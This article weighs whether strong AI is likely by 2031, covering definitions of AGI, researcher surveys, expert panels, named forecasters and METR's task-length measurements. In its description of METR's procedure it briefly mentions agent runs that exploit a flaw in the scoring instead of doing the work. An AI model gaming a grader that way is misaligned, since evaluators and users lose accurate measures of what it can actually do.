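# Whether strong AI is likely within five years, and why longer forecasts are considered unreliable

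## Strong AI, narrow AI and what a forecast of them states

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches capable people across all cognitive tasks, including reasoning, planning, learning and using language. Most researchers and companies now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Narrow AI, which has existed for decades, can do only one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters disagree about whether strong AI will exist by the end of 2031, and many of them regard dates much beyond that as speculation.

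The phrase "strong AI" also has an older meaning. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind and understand things as people do. He argued against this claim with a thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. Readers outside take the answers for fluent Chinese, but the person understands none of it. The argument is about understanding rather than performance, since a program could do every job in an office and still lack a mind in Searle's sense. Forecasts of strong AI are about what systems can do, and they leave open whether those systems would have minds.

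### The definitions in use

Even people who care only about performance set quite different standards for strong AI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined artificial general intelligence in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This measure is economic, and the charter gives no threshold for "most". *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the company put less weight on the term in the principles it published in 2026.

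AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016, uses a stricter test. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A related survey question covers full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions exclude work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service.

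Asking researchers about occupations instead of tasks can move their forecasts by half a century, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In the latest round, the even-odds year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. Grace and colleagues found a gap of about 70 years in the previous round and do not know the cause. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Or they may be more cautious because they are asked to picture particular jobs just before the occupations question.

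Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the psychology of human intelligence instead. AGI, for them, matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results, and adapt the tests to machines. Ten abilities count for 10% each:

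- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100% on their scale, which does not count motor skill, touch or economic value. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They concede that weighting the parts of the score equally is a choice. Different weights would give different scores.

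Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar than any of these. At Davos in January 2026, he defined AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) transcribes and endorses the remark in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. The definition includes the best that human brains have done, so the system would have to come up with a theory like general relativity, or found a new style of painting as Picasso did. Hassabis also includes physical intelligence, up to the level of elite sport.

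The most careful definition of AGI comes from a standing panel of experts and forecasters, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be commercially available and, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard does not rise as AI tools improve people's work.

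Suppose a company sells an AI system that works through a computer, sees, hears and speaks, and costs less than a salary. In every desk profession, it outperforms nine out of ten professionals on 95% of their tasks. But it retains nothing from experience after its training ends, and it keeps track of a job only through the text in front of it. It cannot control a robot well enough to wire a house, and it has never produced a new scientific theory.

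| Definition | Does the imagined system qualify? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Yes, if desk work makes up most of the value | The unstated threshold for "most" |
| 90th-percentile professional, non-physical tasks | Yes | Weak memory spoils only a few tasks in each job |
| HLMI | No | "Every task" includes wiring a house |
| Full automation of labour | No | Electricians and surgeons keep their jobs |
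| Ten psychometric abilities | No, 90% at best | It scores nothing for storing memories |
| All human cognitive capabilities, with physical skill | No | No new theory, no bodily skill |

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage. They write that it would suffer from a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with the total. The definition of strong AI given at the outset doesn't include physical abilities, but the imagined system still falls short of it on memory and perhaps on originality.

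Because these definitions differ so much, people can look at the same products and disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 said it does. The poll defined AGI fairly loosely, as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside the original training.

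### How developers build and run current systems

Today's leading AI systems are large language models with additional software built around them. A developer starts with a neural network, which is a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights are random at first, so the output is gibberish.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then gives it a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the one that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. The weights come to encode grammar, chemistry and the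 plot of *Hamlet* because these help with the prediction, though nobody programs them in.

A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions or complete tasks, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person who chooses between answers, a program that runs the model's code against tests, or a second model. Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check, which partly explains why AI has improved so quickly at programming and mathematics.

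Longer reasoning happens when someone uses the model. Before answering, the model writes out its working, often many pages, where it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. More working uses more computing power per question and tends to give better answers on hard problems. The AI100 panel is an international committee that reviews the field every five years. In 2026 it concluded that the strategy of using ever more data and computing power was reaching limits on both, and that the frontier was shifting toward reasoning and computation at the time of use, according to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026).

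Agent software lets a model carry out a job as well as answer questions. It is an ordinary program that gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and then runs in a loop. In each round, the model outputs a command to use one of the tools, and the program executes it and adds the result to the text the model uses in the next round. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the job is finished or when the budget runs out. Many of these loops can run at the same time and pass work to each other.

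That loop usually doesn't change the weights. An agent that spends a week on a project ends with the same weights it started with, and the information it has gathered about the project is in its notes and the text it can still read. The imagined system's amnesia is an exaggerated version of this.

AI companies also use models to develop new ones. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects public evidence that AI now writes most of the research code at the leading companies, generates and filters pretraining data, and supplies the reward signal in later training.

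### Why "narrow" fits badly

A chess program cannot draft a contract, and more training on chess will not change that. A single language model can draft contracts, correct code, explain a blood test and translate Hungarian with the same set of weights, so "narrow" is an odd word for it. One could still suspect that this breadth is an illusion and that each new model improves only on a few heavily trained tasks.

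Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested whether AI progress is narrow. They drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 judgements from workers with experience of the relevant job. If progress were narrow, success rates would jump abruptly on small groups of tasks. They found little sign of such jumps, and success rates rose broadly across tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The sample contains only tasks that a language model could in principle handle through text, so the results show broad progress in written work but cannot show whether it extends to other work.

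"General" does not fit the models of 2025 either, at least under the psychometric definition. They did very well on knowledge and mathematics but got no credit at all for storing new memories, a profile researchers call jagged. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out in its comparison of AGI definitions that the psychometric one requires parity across every ability, so a jagged profile fails however high its peaks. Words made for people or for chess programs do not describe this combination of strengths and gaps well.

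### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Forecasters who agree on a definition of strong AI can still be predicting different events when they say when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, distinguishes three such events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the third, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" and one of "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

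Feasibility is easy to confuse with adoption. The AI Impacts questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they concern only whether the technology exists. Yet Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as a milestone that requires economic deployment, and some of the survey's respondents may well have read it the same way.

People also disagree about how long the gap lasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it will be long. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and expects its transformative effects to take decades. The history of electricity gives this view some support, as productivity gains across US manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path into stages, and Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI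 as Normal Technology*, give an example of each: language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters, and extreme personalisation of software would be adaptation. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the pair argue that firms must build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulators.

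Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that AI's effects will be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the essay's thesis. Many readers mistook the essay for a prediction that AI will stall. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion, since hundreds of millions of people may have access to a feature that hardly anyone uses. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users turned to them on a given day.

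That last figure can support either side. By the pair's own account, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI made the software choose the model automatically, so one product decision removed a barrier that had stood for a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the main published reply, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system could help with its own deployment, which electricity could not.

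AI companies are the clearest case of fast adoption so far. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that by November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. These firms have no old systems to protect, few regulatory obstacles and staff who built the tool, so adoption in a hospital or a tax office may be very different. But AI research also produces the next model, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy affects whether strong AI will exist by 2031 only indirectly, through the money and data that wide use brings in.

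### How to read a forecast

A usable forecast attaches a probability to an event and a date. If T is the year in which strong AI, on some stated definition, first exists, a full forecast is a curve F(t) that gives the probability that T is year t or earlier. The curve rises with t but need not reach 100%, since strong AI may never exist. The probability for the five-year window from December 2026 is the height of the curve at the end of 2031.

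People usually quote the median, the year at which the curve crosses 50%, but the median alone is a poor guide to the near term. Two forecasters might both give 2040 as their median. One is fairly sure of the timing and puts only a quarter of the probability before 2038. The other is very unsure and puts a quarter before 2030. The first considers strong AI by 2031 a remote possibility, while the second gives it more than a 25% chance. A reader needs at least one more point on the curve, and preferably the quartiles, the years at which it crosses 25% and 75%.

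The expert panel's forecast is an example of a complete statement. Its median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, the overall chance is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, by 2039 and about 40%, not 50%, by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These calculations are approximate because each figure is a separate median over the panel. Reporting that "experts expect AGI in 2050" drops the condition and moves the forecast several years earlier. Letting the panel vote on whether AGI exists is a workaround for the difficulty of recognizing it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will be able to tell whether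 someone has built AGI even after the fact.

Survey answers need further processing to produce a forecast curve. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50%, 90%) and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. They then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The question format had a large effect, as people who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

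An averaged curve also hides disagreement, because a group in which everyone says 30% can produce the same average as a group split between near-certainty and near-zero. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the same data and recommends reporting two points on the curve together with the range of opinion. In that analysis, the median expert's probability that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 was 20%, but the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

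"AGI in 2030" meets none of these requirements. It gives no definition and no probability. The year might be the speaker's median, the most likely year, or a date by which the speaker feels nearly certain, and if the probability distribution has a long tail, these can be a decade or more apart. Hassabis said at Davos that AGI was five to ten years away, which means 2031 to 2036. A few months later, at Stanford, he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus presents the two remarks as a contradiction and sides with the longer estimate. Hassabis may have changed his mind, or been using a looser definition at Stanford. If AGI arrives in 2034, nobody will be able to work out how wrong the Stanford remark was, because Hassabis never gave a probability.

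## What forecasters say about the years to 2031

Current forecasts of the chance of strong AI by the end of 2031 range from under 10% to well over 50%. The low figures come from large surveys and expert panels, and the high ones come mostly from people who work at AI companies or follow them closely. Part of the gap is real disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because people answered different questions at different times.

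### The AI Impacts surveys

In December 2024, AI Impacts sent its fourth survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about one in ten, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The results did not come out until September 2026.

Respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Most of the shift in the date came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, when ChatGPT was released. The date by which respondents gave full automation of labour an even chance is still much later, at 2098.

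Medians are little help in judging the chances by 2031, and the 2023 round has better published detail on the early years. In the journal version of that survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that the researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. Adamczewski reports that the chance reaches 20% in 2031 for HLMI and in 2051 for full automation. The forecast for full automation by 2031 was therefore less than 10%. The chance given to HLMI by 2031 has presumably risen a little since, because the median moved another five years closer in 2024.

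That one in five is an average, raised by a minority who gave high numbers. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, and about 15% of respondents said 50% or more. For full automation within ten years, the median answer was zero. The format of the question affects near-term forecasts too. People asked for the year by which HLMI was 10% likely typically put it five years away, while the answers of people asked for a probability by a fixed year implied ten years.

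The sample also has some known biases. AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it draws on. Grace, who leads the surveys, adds in the *FAQ* on their methods that in 2023 people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than others and expected HLMI sooner. Both biases would make the published dates too late. Sarma and colleagues mention a possible bias the other way, since people who make a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

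### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Together, these answers imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it comes, their median year for its arrival was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

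Because the two medians may belong to different people, their product can be some way off, as three invented experts show:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if it comes | By 2039 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 20%, but the median of the experts' own overall forecasts is 12.5%. Multiplying medians gives the exact overall median if the experts who are most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely to be roughly true, so 20% is probably not far wrong.

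The chance by the end of 2031 must be lower, and estimating it requires an assumption about how the probability builds up before 2039. If it builds up evenly from zero in spring 2026, the chance is about 9% (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.43), because about 43% of the time to 2039 will have passed by the end of 2031. However, an even build-up gives early dates a relatively high probability. A lognormal curve, which starts close to zero, rises and then has a long tail, fits the panel's three dates (2039, 2050 and 2065) fairly well and gives only 3% or 4%. The panel's median expert therefore seems to consider AGI by 2031 unlikely but far from impossible.

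Using a panel vote to decide whether AGI exists may have made the forecast dates somewhat later, because panellists had to predict both when AGI would arrive and how quickly their colleagues would recognise it. A system could meet the definition for a year or two before a majority agreed that it did.

Another of the panel's results is easy to misread. In the first wave, in summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including a "rapid" one, and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid". According to a reader's comment on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario and later corrected the wording. The two differ because if every panellist were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would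 choose "rapid", the average would be 23% even though nobody expected it to be the most common choice.

Economists seem to be more sceptical than AI specialists about very fast progress. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* covers a study of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. The economists gave a 14% probability to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI does years of research in days and acts with the independence of a chief executive. They gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI runs laboratories semi-autonomously and finishes complex projects under supervision. Someone who forecasts small effects on jobs may still expect very capable AI. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from 61.9% to 59.3% by 2030.

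The panel's forecasts already look somewhat slow. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected the best AI to reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours on software tasks by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate. This means it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR put one of Anthropic's models at 3.1 hours.

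### Metaculus and named forecasters

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts and the site combines them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that Metaculus's median date for the first publicly announced general AI system moved 22 years earlier between January 2022 and June 2025, from 2055 to 2033. That median puts the chance of such an announcement by the end of 2031 below one half, though probably not far below.

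The AI Futures Project expects faster progress. Its model simulates how AI that helps with AI research would speed up that research. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose which experiments to run, found that this skill had been doubling every three months. When researchers tried adding that trend to the model in October 2026, the median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The probability that better research judgement alone would set off ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that skill on short, easily checked tasks carries over to research at the leading companies. One new measurement moved the median by a year and a half, so the model's dates depend heavily on inputs that researchers have only begun to measure.

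The Project's forecasts are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. A delay caused by a government pause or an agreement between companies to slow down would not prove them wrong. An unconditional forecast would have to include the chance of such a delay.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the Project, has a reputation for predicting AGI in 2027 because of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were "somewhat longer". The two can differ by years. For example, if a lognormal forecast made in April 2025 has a median wait of four years and a spread (σ) of 0.8, its most likely wait is the median times e^(−σ²), or 4 × 0.53, which is about 2.1 years. Its peak is therefore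 in 2027 and its median in 2029.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a conversation from late November 2026 between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher known for longer forecasts. Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50% that AI will have improved itself beyond the competence of any human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Press reports have said that he moved his date back from 2027 to 2034, but 2034 is not his current view. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was his most likely year rather than his median, so comparing it with a later median exaggerates any delay.

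Erdil, the sceptic in this debate, puts the same event at about 20%. Both men told Patel that this is not a huge difference, and it looks small beside the gap between Erdil and the expert panel. The panel's median expert doesn't reach 20% until around 2039, about a decade later than Erdil. The panel's standard is also arguably easier to meet, because its AGI has to beat nine in ten professionals, while Erdil's has to beat every human expert.

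By the time *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave two estimates in 2026, which together range from about 2030 to 2036. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help.

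### Why the numbers are so far apart

| Forecast | When made | Event | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, from Adamczewski | 2023 | HLMI | 20% |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Under 10% |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI, by panel vote | About 3–9%, by interpolation |
| Metaculus, from *Futures with Digital Minds* | June 2025 | First general AI system | Under 50% |
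| AI Futures Model, from *TasteVal* | October 2026 | Superintelligence | Over 50%, if nothing slows development |
| Erdil, from Patel | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | Over 20% |
| Kokotajlo, from Patel | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% |

Differing definitions don't explain most of the variation in these forecasts. If they did, harder events would have lower probabilities, but the table shows nearly the opposite. Superintelligence is the most demanding event listed and has one of the highest probabilities. Definitions do matter a great deal within one person's or group's forecasts. Erdil gives a one-in-five chance that AI will beat every expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040. Clark's 60% is for a system that can do AI research, and such a system might still be unable to run a hospital ward or wire a house.

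People who work at AI companies expect much more from AI than people outside them. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, compared with 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Some of that second gap may reflect real differences between jobs, since a programmer's job is easier for current AI than a plumber's.

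Researchers are divided in the same way. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies. Company staff can see unreleased models and internal measurements. They also have money and reputation at stake, and people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join such companies. Their forecasts still deserve some weight, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months company leaders had only slightly overestimated progress, while superforecasters had greatly underestimated it.

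Experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing which expert to trust would therefore still leave about half of the uncertainty.

The date of a forecast matters more than usual because AI produced significant mathematical results in the autumn of 2026. The AI Impacts answers, the panel's spring forecasts, the interviews by Field and colleagues and the Metaculus figure all predate those results. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) records that in September AI produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute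 offers a million dollars for each.

In 2025 the expert panel's median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less, according to Sarma and colleagues. AI did it about a year later. The 60% forecast wasn't necessarily a mistake, but hardly anyone who gave it can have expected this to happen so soon. Anyone who shares the panel's spring view of when AGI will arrive should probably now expect it earlier. It is hard to say how much earlier, because most professional work isn't as easy to check as a proof.

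The Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers took place in the first nine days of October, so its respondents could have known about Navier–Stokes. Playtech reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. In total, 66% said AGI already exists or will arrive by about the end of the five-year window. But 52.4% also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of respondents must hold both views, and either expect the breakthrough soon or believe it has already happened. The poll's loose definition and small sample make it a weak guide to the exact share of researchers who expect AGI by then, and that share is not the probability that AGI will arrive.

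Forecasters shortened their timelines again in November, after METR published a report on the pace of research inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but that many others are making a correction they should have made months earlier, because the companies had already been describing their internal pace in public.

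## The case that strong AI is likely by 2031

Most people who expect strong AI by 2031 make the same argument. The methods behind recent progress are still working, and the length of tasks that AI can finish has been growing exponentially. If this continued for a few more years, AI would be able to do most AI research, which would speed up the remaining progress. The AI Futures Project has worked out the most detailed version of this argument. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has made a similar argument since 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that powerful AI capabilities were two or three years away, which would mean January 2028 at the latest.

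### Why progress might continue

Todd expected the four main sources of recent progress to keep producing gains until 2028 and perhaps until 2032: larger base models, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agent software.

Two trends behind these methods multiply each other. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, and better algorithms let the same computing power achieve about three times as much each year. Their product, effective compute, therefore grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow roughly 250,000-fold in five years. A similar increase separates GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, from GPT-4, which beat most school-leavers at university entrance exams. Todd expected that by about 2028 some company would have trained a model with an equally large increase in effective compute over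 GPT-4.

Scaling up existing methods has also overcome obstacles that sceptics considered fundamental. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI agents could not do serious work until they became a hundred times more reliable or learned continually from experience. Two months later, programmers were leaving Claude Opus 4.5 to finish substantial projects by itself. Wiblin knows of no progress on continual learning in between. Instead, more data and computing power had made mistakes rarer at each step of a long job.

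If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes it 90% of the time. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the job that a model can finish half the time. If errors fall by a constant percentage each year, the length of the jobs a model can finish grows exponentially, and users may see a sudden jump from useless to useful.

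An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of getting AI to complete a task had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a person, even as the tasks became much longer. This is evidence against the objection that AI is managing longer tasks because developers use more and more computing power per question, and that it will eventually cost more than the people it replaces. Wiblin made this objection in January 2026 and has since largely withdrawn it.

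Todd singles out these years because spending and research staff cannot keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. Either strong AI arrives by about then, or progress probably slows considerably.

### How METR measures task length

The growth in task length is the best-known evidence for short timelines, and it comes from METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

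1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
2. Skilled people with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
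3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of length counts as an equal step. The chance of success on a task of length t can then be written as

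p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h × 4^(−1/b).

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a b of 0.85 has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. It succeeds on about 91% of one-hour tasks and 31% of forty-hour tasks. These lengths are how long the tasks take people, and the agent is usually several times faster.

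A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time on average, but its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again helps only with the mixed cases.

### What the trend implies

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Wiblin puts the rate since 2024 at one every four months.

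The pace of AI progress has surprised people who follow it professionally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about half that length, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, though. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often estimated how long they take people instead of timing anyone. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

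METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

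Going from 3.1 hours to a working month of 167 hours is an increase of about 54 times, or 5.75 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI reaches a working month at 80% success in spring 2028. At seven months per doubling, the date is autumn 2029, and at twelve it is early 2032.

Other success rates give very different dates. The table below sets the 50% horizon in May 2026 at 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range. The 99% horizon of about four minutes comes from the example curve above. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones.

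| Success rate | Horizon in May 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | If a doubling takes 4 months | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.75 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | 11.2 | Early 2030 | Late 2032 | Mid-2037 |

At 80% success, the trend could slow to about a third of its recent speed and still reach tasks that take a person a working month before the end of 2031. This large margin is the best reason to take the argument seriously. But a company that wants to do without human staff needs a success rate above 80%. At 99%, each doubling of task length can take no more than about six months, which leaves much less room for a slowdown.

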